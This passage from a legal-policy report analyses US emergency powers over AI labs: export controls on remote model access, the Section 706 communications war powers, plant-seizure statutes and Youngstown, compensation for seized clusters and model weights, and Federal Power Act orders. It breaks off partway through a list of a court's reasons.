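A company can also argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers, but without the APA it generally has to show that the agency did something the statute clearly forbids. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, which rarely succeeds. The doubts about remote access are serious, but a judge might find the statute unclear and leave the order in place.

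The gap would be narrower in practice than in law, because judges also defer to the government in IEEPA cases and can consider classified evidence that the company never sees. Outside court, a company can apply for the license or appeal within the Commerce Department. It is also entitled to a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty, but it would have to risk a violation to get that hearing.

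Anthropic never sued, but one of its customers did. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing that it went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made the case moot.

HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may bring faster results than litigation. Anthropic recovered its models in 18 days, about as long as it had waited for its first injunction against the Pentagon in March. In the March case, however, it could bring claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

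The next such order might not shut out Americans. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to say it may collect users' citizenship. A lab that can sort its users by nationality could keep serving Americans while it negotiates. That would give the lab more leverage and make such orders easier for the government to issue.

### Is this a licensing system?

Trump's executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The June 12 letter did not violate this disclaimer, because the disclaimer covers only that section and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also noted that the disclaimer "does not speak to export controls."

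The administration says it runs a voluntary program and used export controls once, against a specific danger. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the administration's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order itself rejects "overly burdensome regulation." Sacks described the controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. On this view, an occasional letter burdens the industry less than a law requiring every developer to get approval.

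Critics across the political spectrum think the threat of another letter makes the program compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Their main evidence is that on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release.

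The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is an inference about motive, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but developers could no longer assume that refusing a request was safe. No rule requires permission to release a model, so the arrangement is not legally a licensing system. For a lab with many foreign customers, it comes close to one in practice, because the government can impose a license requirement within hours and a court is unlikely to stop it.

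It also lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal that an ordinary licensing law would provide. In June, after the government had restricted the Anthropic and OpenAI models, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called its way of approving releases an "almost vibes-based system," according to PYMNTS. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not release it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that as of October 13 it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model and exclude the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under a secret framework.

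Many of the critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Days before the letter, its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that such decisions take account of third-party assessments, with protection against political favoritism.

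Other proposals concern the standards themselves. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing the capability thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, much as Commerce publishes performance limits for chips. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could list the technical features that worry it in a temporary export-control category, so that every developer would know them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though courts have not decided whether weights are speech.

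The Remote Access Security Act would settle the main legal doubt in the government's favor by giving Commerce clear authority over remote use. Because the act would amend ECRA, ECRA's exemption from APA review would also cover the new authority unless Congress changed the exemption.

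## Controlling communications under Section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close a communications facility or put a federal department in charge of it, whereas export controls and IEEPA mostly let the government forbid a company to do business. Section 706 appears in Title 47 of the U.S. Code as section 606, its original number, under the heading "War powers of President." Congress wrote it for telephones, telegraphs and radio, so its use against an AI company would depend on how much of the company's work counts as communication.

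### What each subsection allows

| Subsection | What must come first | What the president may do | How long | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority messages | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers put chosen messages first | Any period during the war | None, but carriers get immunity from liability |
| (c) Radio stations and some emitting devices | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Change communications rules, close stations and remove their equipment, or let a department use or control them | No fixed limit | Just compensation for use or control |
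| (d) Wire facilities | A proclaimed state or threat of war | The same, for wire facilities | Up to six months after the war or threat ends | Just compensation for use or control |

Subsection (b) prohibits obstructing communications by force during a war.

Under (c) and (d), the president must also judge the action necessary for national security or defense. A closure under (c) that rests on a declared national emergency should end when the emergency does. It is less clear what would end a closure that rests on a proclaimed "disaster." Subsection (d) also lets Congress end the wire powers early by concurrent resolution, but such a resolution has probably had no legal force since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling.

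The president decides what compensation is just and asks Congress for the money. An owner who rejects the figure gets 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. If the president offered $40 million for the use of a fiber network, the owner could take $30 million at once. If a court then valued the use at $60 million, the government would owe another $30 million. Section 706 does not provide compensation for a closure, so the owner of a closed facility would have to rely on the Constitution's protection against takings.

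A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of only $5,000. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or 20 years for disobeying with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The president can amend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) only in ways the FCC itself could. The FCC has no general authority to license AI training, so a president could not create a licensing system for it by rewriting FCC rules.

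### The takeover of the wires in 1918

Section 706 grew out of the Radio Act of 1912, which let the president close radio stations in time of war, public peril or disaster. President Wilson used that act in World War I to put all radio stations under the Navy (Opderbeck, *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*).

Seizing the wires required a new law, which Congress passed as a joint resolution on July 16, 1918. Six days later, Wilson issued a proclamation taking possession of every telegraph and telephone system in the country. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, took control at midnight on July 31. Little changed inside the companies, because Wilson had told their managers and employees in the proclamation to carry on as usual and had let the companies keep paying regular dividends. Wilson later took the undersea cables too.

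The courts barely interfered. When South Dakota challenged the telephone rates that Burleson had set, the Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). It held that courts had no power to review a claim of "mere excess or abuse of discretion."

The wartime resolution had lapsed by World War II. In June 1941, the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* concluded that Section 706 already let President Roosevelt control radio stations, but that no statute gave him similar power over cables. Its author thought Roosevelt could act under the Constitution anyway, but recommended legislation "to put the matter beyond doubt."

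Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Eight days later, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended extending the president's radio powers to wire communications. The committee argued that the military might need a particular line immediately, with no time to negotiate with one of several thousand telephone companies. It added that no agency planned a general takeover. The extension became law in January 1942 and is now subsection (d).

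President Truman revoked Roosevelt's order in 1947. Bullock and colleagues overlook the order when they write that no one has ever used subsection (c). The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce also overlooks it in his JURIST commentary, *No Congressional Approval Needed*, where he writes that no one has ever used any of the war powers in Section 706. The section has had little use since the 1940s, but Matthew Conaty, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who once worked at the FCC, told the Boston public broadcaster GBH that presidents have continued to include it in their plans for keeping the government running after a catastrophe.

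### The "kill switch" debate of 2010

In 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced S. 3480, a bill on the president's powers during a cyberattack. Critics said it contained an internet "kill switch." Lieberman, who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, replied that the president could already "arguably" shut down much of the country's communications under Section 706. The sponsors' fact sheet, *Myth v Reality* (2011), called this authority "nearly unchecked."

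The committee's report on the bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), dropped the word "arguably" and stated that the president could take over wire communications and shut down a network. But the committee was unsure whether the president could order a milder step, such as blocking one piece of malicious code. It also doubted that Section 706 let the president direct companies outside the communications industry, such as electricity generators.

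The sponsors had an incentive to describe existing law so broadly, because it made their bill look like a restraint. The bill, which never became law, would have limited emergency measures to the least disruptive ones available and required Congress to approve any that lasted more than 120 days.

The committee may have been too cautious about milder steps. In its 1941 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that a president could control a radio station just enough to stop particular messages, without taking it over. The House committee wrote that subsection (d) would give the president "in substance the same power" over wires. A president could therefore argue that the power to control a network includes ordering it to block one chatbot.

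The doubt about whether Section 706 covers other industries matters more for AI. If it does not cover a power plant that merely uses a network, it may not cover a data center that does the same.

### Is a data center a wire facility?

Subsection (d) applies to any "facility or station for wire communication." The Communications Act defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition includes all "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to the transmission, such as those that receive, forward and deliver messages.

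The government could argue that a data center is full of apparatus "incidental" to transmission by wire, because thousands of accelerators constantly send each other signals by cable during training. But the machines in an automated factory do the same, and Congress probably did not mean to let presidents close factories when it amended a communications law. "Incidental" is better read as covering only equipment that supports transmission, which would exclude accelerators that exchange signals in order to train a model.

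The D.C. Circuit's 2005 decision in *American Library Association v. FCC* supports this reading. The court struck down an FCC rule requiring televisions and other devices to recognize a code that limited copying of broadcasts. It held that the Communications Act gave the FCC authority over receiving equipment only while the equipment was engaged in transmission, not over what it did with a program afterward. The case concerned the FCC's powers, but the court was interpreting the same list of instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus and services.

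A wartime president would ask for more deference than the FCC received, and could cite *Dakota Central*. But in that case, no one disputed that the telephone companies ran telephone systems. The Court deferred to Wilson on whether to use his power, while a data center's owner would be disputing whether the power applied at all. *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, an article in the Federal Communications Law Journal, reaches a similar conclusion on a different question, arguing that the plain language of the Communications Act makes it very unlikely that the FCC could override state laws on AI.

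### The device clause

A president facing a domestic emergency, with no threat of war, would have to use subsection (c). Besides radio stations, it covers any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles."

Bullock and colleagues suggest that this language could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centers used for AI, because they can emit radiation in that range and can help people navigate. They note that some servers might not be covered because they communicate through optical fiber, and that future devices operating above 100 gigahertz would fall outside the range. They also warn that courts might reject this reading.

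The frequency test is the easier of the two to meet. Processors commonly run at a few gigahertz, and their circuits leak weak radio signals. The light in a fiber-optic cable fails the test because its frequency is nearly 2,000 times the upper limit, but the electronics in a server connected to the cable still emit radio waves.

The navigation test is a much bigger problem for the government. According to the U.S. Code's notes, the clause, which Congress added in 1951, was concerned with radio facilities that might help an enemy navigate. An enemy bomber could steer toward a radio transmitter from many miles away, but it could not follow the faint radio signals that leak from a server inside a building.

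The five-mile limit makes sense if it refers to the range of a signal. On that reading, the clause covers beacons and some transmitters, and almost nothing in a data center. The government might answer that a server can run mapping software, which is an aid to navigation. But a mapping service's directions work equally well at any distance, so the limit would then have little purpose.

### A public chatbot

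Suppose the president proclaims a threat of war and orders a lab to close the servers behind its public chatbot because foreign agents are using it to plan attacks. The government would emphasize that the servers receive and send messages by wire. The lab would reply that it answers messages and does not carry them for anyone, just as a bank does not become a telephone company by taking instructions by telephone.

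The lab seems to have the better argument, though the answer might differ for a service that also delivers messages between its users. Under *American Library Association*, the government might be able to control the equipment that sends and receives the chatbot's messages, but it would have trouble extending that control to the accelerators that compute the answers.

The president could avoid the question by ordering internet providers to block the chatbot, because their networks are much more clearly facilities for wire communication. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by the office of Rep. Eshoo, a sponsor of that bill to limit Section 706, notes that the internet's decentralized design prevents anyone from simply shutting it down. Blocking a single service is much more practical.

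In an emergency without a threat of war, the president could use only the part of this power that covers radio. Cell towers and satellite links use radio, so the president could try to use subsection (c) to make mobile and satellite companies block the chatbot. People on home or office cable connections could still use it, as could anyone whose phone was on their Wi-Fi, unless the government also claimed that every Wi-Fi router was a radio station.

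Any such order would face a serious First Amendment challenge. The 1941 opinion concluded that the president could stop messages even though the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor radio. It did not discuss the First Amendment, and courts have protected speech much more strongly since then. The government would need evidence of a specific danger, and even then a judge might ask why it could not block the foreign agents' accounts instead.

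### A closed training cluster

Suppose a lab spends months training a model on 50,000 of its own accelerators, with no outside users. The training data is already on site, and almost nothing leaves the building until the run is over. If the finished weights filled two terabytes, a connection of 100 gigabits per second could then send them out in less than three minutes.

The government would find it very hard to classify this cluster as a facility for wire communication. Its only real argument would be that the accelerators send traffic to each other, but by that reasoning nearly every modern machine would be a communications facility. A court that took the major questions doctrine seriously would be unlikely to find such a broad power in a 1942 amendment about telephone and telegraph lines.

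The building probably also has a room of routers that connect it to the outside world, and that room looks much more like a wire facility. During a threat of war, the president could plausibly close the room and have the routers removed, but that would not justify removing the accelerators elsewhere in the building. Closing the room would stop the lab from sending the weights out over the network but might not stop the training.

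### Fiber links between data centers

Subsection (d) covers fiber more clearly than any other part of AI infrastructure. A fiber-optic cable is a cable, or at least a "like connection," and its purpose is to carry signals from one place to another.

Subsection (d) should apply even if a lab or cloud company owns the fiber and carries nobody else's messages. In 1941, the House committee justified the new power partly by noting that companies "engaged in other businesses" owned thousands of miles of wire. Subsection (d) also omits the word "carrier," the term that limits subsection (a).

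If a lab had split one training run between Ohio and Virginia, closing the link between them could stall the run or force the lab to continue at one site with fewer accelerators. The president could instead leave the link open and let the Defense Department use it for its own traffic, but the government would then have to pay. A declared emergency over cyberattacks or the power grid would not be enough for either step.

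### Priority for defense traffic

Subsection (a) could fill the gap that the Commerce Department's rules on rated orders leave in network access, but only during a war.

Conaty thinks this subsection is more dangerous than its modest purpose suggests. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, he warns that a president could use it to slow down online forums the administration considers hostile, or the data centers behind them. His argument has three main parts:

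1. The act does not define "war," and presidents have recently stretched that idea. Trump, for example, described the presence of a Venezuelan gang as an invasion in order to deport its alleged members.
2. The few court decisions are old and very deferential. In a Cold War case, *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC*, judges cited the "menace" of communist aggression in rejecting a complaint that the FCC had reassigned radio frequencies without notice and comment.
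3. The FCC has repeatedly tried to treat internet providers as common carriers, which would bring their internet service within the subsection.

The first part of the argument is plausible, because the D.C. Circuit referred to an "active military conflict" in Anthropic's case, and a president could use similar language to claim that the country was at war. But Congress wrote "threat of war" into subsections (c) and (d) and left it out of (a), which suggests that a threat is not enough for priority orders.

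The third part became weaker in January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's latest attempt to treat broadband providers as common carriers. AT&T is still a carrier when it provides telephone service, but that would not obviously let the president rearrange its internet traffic. A lab that sells access to a chatbot is even less like a carrier than a broadband provider is.

The power to prioritize traffic is also poorly suited to punishing a website or chatbot, because putting military messages first slows other traffic only when a network is congested. To slow one chatbot on an uncongested network, the president would have to order a carrier to delay the chatbot's traffic, but subsection (a) authorizes only "preference or priority" for essential communications.

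Conaty proposes defining war using the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into combat. He would also extend the FCC's ban on censorship to priority orders and give companies expedited review in the D.C. Circuit. Extending the ban would close a gap because, according to the 1941 opinion, the existing ban does not stop the president.

### Bills to limit the power

Most of these legal doubts would matter only if someone sued the government, and an administration could act first. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reported that Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, warned in January 2020 that a president would need only a favorable opinion from the attorney general to shut down the internet or cut off one service. On November 30, 2026, Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'*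 reported a similar warning from David Frum, a writer who worked in the George W. Bush administration.

Joyce worries more about threats than about shutdowns. A president could privately warn mobile companies that they risk losing control of their networks unless they stop carrying certain content. The same threat could persuade a company to drop an AI service.

Congress has considered several ways to limit Section 706. After the kill-switch debate, Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced a new version of their bill, the *Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act of 2011*, which added a section called the "Internet Freedom Act." Neither version passed.

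The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act, a bipartisan bill sponsored by then-Representative Anna Eshoo, would go much further. A summary from the Office of Rep. Eshoo sets out its main requirements:

- The president could act only against an "imminent and specific threat" to human life or national security, and the action would have to be narrowly tailored and the least restrictive means available.
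- The president would have to notify congressional leaders and senior officials before acting or within 12 hours afterward.
- The action would lapse 48 hours after that notice unless Congress approved it, with votes from at least three-fifths of each chamber and a quarter of the minority party.
- Providers and their customers could claim compensation for their losses, and companies that complied would be protected from lawsuits.

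If a president closed the fiber links between a lab's data centers at noon on a Monday, congressional leaders would have to receive notice by midnight. Without approval, the links could reopen by midnight on Wednesday, 60 hours after they closed. The lab and customers who had lost service could claim their losses.

Under the bill's voting rule, two-fifths of either chamber could end a shutdown during a real attack, even if most members thought the shutdown necessary. The 48-hour limit could be extended if Congress could not meet and all four party leaders agreed. Congress has not passed the bill, and the bill would not settle whether a data center is a facility for wire communication.

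## Taking possession of data centers and factories

Section 706 covers only communications facilities, so a president who wanted to take over a chip factory or a training cluster would need another law. News reports might call any such move "nationalization," a word people use for four different things that the law treats separately.

### Four things called nationalization

The mildest form of government control is directing a company's output. The company keeps its property and managers, but the government decides who gets the product. Priority and allocation orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA) work this way.

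The government can take possession of a plant, run it temporarily and then return it. The owner keeps title and collects rent. Three statutes still allow this for factories, and the U.S. Code section *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* allows it for federally licensed power projects such as dams.

When the government takes title to property, it becomes the owner, usually through condemnation, a court proceeding in which it pays for the property. Title II of the DPA once gave the government broad power to take title to materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Nicastro (2024) testified to Congress that this power ended on June 30, 1953, under that year's amendments to the act. The remaining condemnation laws mostly concern land, so the government could more easily condemn the site of a data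 center than the chips inside it.

The government can become an investor in a company by acquiring shares. In 2025, the Defense Department used the DPA to buy preferred shares in MP Materials, a mining company, and the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel with money from a different law. Both companies agreed to the deals, and no emergency statute clearly lets a president force an AI lab to issue shares. H.R. 7688 would set conditions on equity investments under the DPA, according to the Congressional Research Service.

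### The steel mills in 1952

The leading case on seizing industry began in late 1951, when the steel companies and their union could not agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to the federal Wage Stabilization Board, but its report failed to settle it. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly all their weapons contained steel. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

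Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. Truman's order let the companies continue paying dividends and debts, but it gave Sawyer the power to set wages and working conditions, which were the subject of the dispute. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. On June 2, eight weeks after Truman's order, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

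Truman could have used other laws:

- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him seek a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days. When Congress wrote that act, the House rejected a proposal to add a seizure power by more than three to one.
- Title II of the DPA, then still in force, allowed condemnation. The government's lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming."
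- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a military order, but he had placed no such orders with the steel companies.

Justice Tom Clark noted that the government never explained why it had not used section 18. The need for speed did not justify bypassing it, because in September 1918 the government had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania factory and seized it the same day.

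Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman. Being commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. His order cited the national emergency he had declared in 1950, but that declaration could not give him a power that Congress had withheld.

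### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions by their relationship to the will of Congress:

1. **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its maximum, and anyone challenging the action has a heavy burden.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
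3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had set out ways to obtain industrial property and Truman had chosen a different one. He also rejected the argument that Truman gained power over industry at home by sending troops to Korea. He warned that presidents could otherwise enlarge their control of the country through their own foreign ventures.

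### The seizure laws that survive

| | Section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | 10 U.S.C. 4882 | 50 U.S.C. 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A national-security need for prompt delivery | War, or when war is imminent | War |
| What the owner must have done | Refused or failed to fill an order | Refused an order | Nothing, under its broadest clause |
| What the president may take | Any plant, mine or other facility of the owner | A plant that makes military supplies or could readily be converted to make them | Any factory, or part of one |
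| Payment | Fair and just rental | Fair and just rental | Just compensation, with half the president's figure paid first |

Section 18 is the only one of these laws that a president could use in peacetime, and it requires no declared emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the order must be for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions other agencies now perform. A willful refusal can bring up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

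For an order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Either chamber can then disapprove the order, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes probably makes that disapproval ineffective. If accelerators cost $30,000 each, $25 million would buy only 833 of them. The government could try to split a larger purchase into several orders, but a court might see that as evasion.

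Commerce's priority rules still rest partly on the Selective Service Act (15 C.F.R. § 700.1). But the government could not necessarily take a company's plant for ignoring an ordinary rated order, because section 18 of the act requires the government to tell the company that it is placing the order under that section.

The wartime law at 10 U.S.C. 4882, *Industrial mobilization*, lets the president act through the head of any department. It replaced provisions that go back to 1916. Congress placed it at section 2538 in 1993 and renumbered it in a 2021 law that took effect in 2022. The third law, from 1917, is mainly about ships, aircraft and military supplies. One clause, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets the president "requisition and take over" a factory even if the government has no contract with its owner.

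A cabinet secretary probably could not seize a plant on their own authority under any of these laws. In *Executive Order 12742* of January 1991, President George H.W. Bush delegated the power to place orders but withheld what he called the "taking authority."

The seizures Clark described in 1918 followed refusals or failures to fill compulsory military orders. Section 18 and 10 U.S.C. 4882 now cover that situation. The last large wave of seizures came in World War II, and many of them relied on a labor-disputes law whose power to seize plants ended in 1946. There is no publicly known modern seizure under the three surviving laws, so courts would have little recent practice to guide them.

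What counts as "war" is also unclear. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported in June that war with Iran had strained American munitions reserves. A president could argue that such a conflict triggers the wartime laws. But Congress has not declared war since World War II, and Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the steel case that during the fighting in Korea the country was not at war "in the only constitutional way in which it can be." Jackson thought a state of war could exist without a declaration. 10 U.S.C. 4882 gives a president more latitude because it includes the phrase "when war is imminent," which 50 U.S.C. 82 does not.

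### Is a training cluster a plant?

Suppose a lab with 50,000 accelerators refuses to train a cyber-defense model for the armed forces, and the president wants to take over its cluster.

Under section 18, the government would rely on the words "other facility," which could easily describe a data center. The lab would reply that the facility must be capable of producing the "articles or materials" the government ordered, and that training is a service. Section 18, unlike the DPA, does not mention services. The government could try ordering the finished weights on drives and calling them an article. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things, not digital data. The lab seems to have the better argument.

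The lab has an even stronger case under 10 U.S.C. 4882, which repeatedly refers to manufacturing. A computing cluster doesn't make arms or ammunition, and its output would count as "necessary supplies" only on a strained reading of the phrase.

The government's best textual argument for taking a data center rests on 50 U.S.C. 82, which defines "factory" to include a building used for "manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process." Training a model is a process in the ordinary sense, but a court would probably read "any process" alongside the words before it and limit it to industrial processes, especially in a law about ships and war material. The government's case would be stronger if the model guided military drones, because the law counts any aircraft as a "ship" and covers equipment for airplanes.

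Seizing a chip factory is much easier to classify than seizing a computing cluster. If a memory manufacturer refused a valid section 18 order for chips that only the armed forces would use, the president could take its American plant under Jackson's first category, which covers actions Congress has authorized. Seizing a cluster would also fall in that category if a court accepted the government's reading of one of the statutes.

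If no statute covered the cluster, the president could argue that the seizure belonged in Jackson's second category, since Congress has never considered whether to let presidents seize data centers. The lab would answer that Congress has decided when presidents may seize industrial property, and that it let the DPA's broader seizure power lapse. That would put the seizure in the third category, along with Truman's. The lab would probably win, because Jackson reasoned from Congress's rules for industrial property in general.

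A real attack might change the result. Clark thought that where Congress had laid down no procedure, a president's independent power depended on the gravity of the crisis. Justice Harold Burton distinguished the steel dispute from an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Frankfurter left open whether a short seizure would be lawful if it ended automatically unless Congress approved. A president who took a cluster for three days to stop hackers from destroying the power grid, and immediately asked Congress for authority, would therefore have a stronger case than Truman had, but one who took it to give the government a permanent lead in AI would not.

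### Whether the weights come with the building

None of the three statutes mentions information. If the government lawfully took possession of a lab's data center, it could argue that the model weights on the servers are part of the facility, like the machine settings in a factory. That argument is reasonable if officials need the weights to produce what the lab refused to supply.

The legal case for taking possession is weaker if officials want to copy the model weights and take them elsewhere. The statutes provide for rent, which implies that the owner gets the property back. The government can return a building, but a lab could never be sure that officials had returned every copy of a model.

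Another problem is that a lab may not own the data center that stores its weights. If a cloud company owned it, refused an order and lost possession of it, the lab itself would not have refused an order, and its weights would not obviously be part of the cloud company's "facility." The lab might also have encrypted the weights and kept the keys somewhere else, and the seizure statutes do not expressly require anyone to hand over a key.

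### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Courts usually award market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and for temporary possession they usually start with rent. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the lab's 50,000 accelerators would rent for $216 million over 60 days. If the president set compensation at that amount under 50 U.S.C. 82, the lab would get half, $108 million, at once and could sue for the rest of what it thought it was owed.

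Rent would not cover the delay to the lab's next model. If the lab expected that model to earn $400 million a month, a two-month interruption might cost it $800 million, or more if a competitor released a similar model first. Courts ordinarily do not award compensation for such lost profits, but the lab could cite *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha during World War II, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could recover for the lost value of its customer routes because it had no way to serve those customers during the seizure. A lab that could keep its customers by renting accelerators elsewhere would have a weaker claim.

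Weights are harder to price than computing time because labs don't sell frontier weights on an open market. The cost of training is a poor guide, since a model that cost $1 billion to train might earn several times that or become obsolete within months. Fair compensation also depends on whether the weights stay secret. If the government used a copy and kept it secure, the lab could go on selling access, and a license fee might be enough. If the copy leaked, competitors could run the model without paying, and the lab could lose most of its value.

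An illegal seizure could leave the owner worse off than a legal one. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money later. The Court doubted that owners could recover for property officials took unlawfully, and it expected damages to be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement." A lab could cite both points in seeking an immediate injunction. But in April 2026, the D.C. Circuit gave Anthropic's financial losses little weight during a military conflict, so a lab would do well to emphasize harm that money could not repair.

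### A lab without its staff

The practical objection to seizing a lab is that much of its value lies in its employees. Truman could keep the steel mills running because their managers and workers stayed. AI engineers might not stay, and none of the surviving statutes lets the government conscript them. Without them, officials might have a cluster and a half-trained model but nobody who understood why earlier training runs had failed.

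Running an existing model takes far fewer people than building a new one. The government would need the weights, the software that serves them, and technicians to maintain the accelerators. Cloud companies and defense contractors employ such technicians. The Defense Department has already run Claude on systems that Anthropic could not access, which suggests that a model can remain useful without its maker's daily help.

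That would be enough for an emergency lasting weeks. Over a year or two, the model would fall behind competing models, and the government would need researchers to train a replacement. It could offer high salaries, but some of the best candidates might be the people who had just quit.

The statutes still in force fit chip factories best, but a data center with a finished AI model would be much easier for the government to operate. A chip factory would be difficult to run from the first day because it needs experienced technicians, a constant supply of chemicals and parts, and service from foreign equipment makers that a president cannot seize.

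## Emergency powers over electricity for data centers

The government can affect whether a data center runs through its electricity supply, without seizing it. A large training cluster can use as much electricity as a city. Officials can help supply it by keeping power plants open or paying for transmission lines, or they can make it give up grid power during a shortage. Unlike the seizure laws, these powers are used regularly, and several recent orders mention data centers.

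### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

Congress passed this emergency power in 1935 and transferred it to the secretary of energy in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The secretary can use it without a presidential declaration. The U.S. Code's *Title 16* lets the secretary act during a war in which the United States is engaged, or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines or fuel, or "other causes." The secretary can then, without notice or a hearing, order facilities to be connected temporarily and require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" will best meet the emergency.

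The section's 90-day limit applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental law, which in practice includes most orders to run a coal plant or a diesel generator. The secretary can renew such an order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must first consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule. The order must also limit operation to the hours needed to meet the emergency. If complying with the order causes a company to break an environmental rule, the company is not legally in violation, even if a court later sets the order aside.

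### Coal plants kept open

In May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, shortly before its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, describes similar orders Wright later issued for plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado. In June 2026 he ordered a 465-megawatt coal unit near Orlando to keep running. *DOE orders OUC’s 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department wanted the unit partly to serve potential data centers, although Florida was at "normal risk" for long-term energy adequacy.

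Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the Campbell order, and three judges unanimously vacated it on September 11, 2026. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), section 202(c) requires a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department in particular, not by the states. The court gave three reasons:

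1. The word "emergency," and the examples that follow it, point to a shortfall that needs immediate action.
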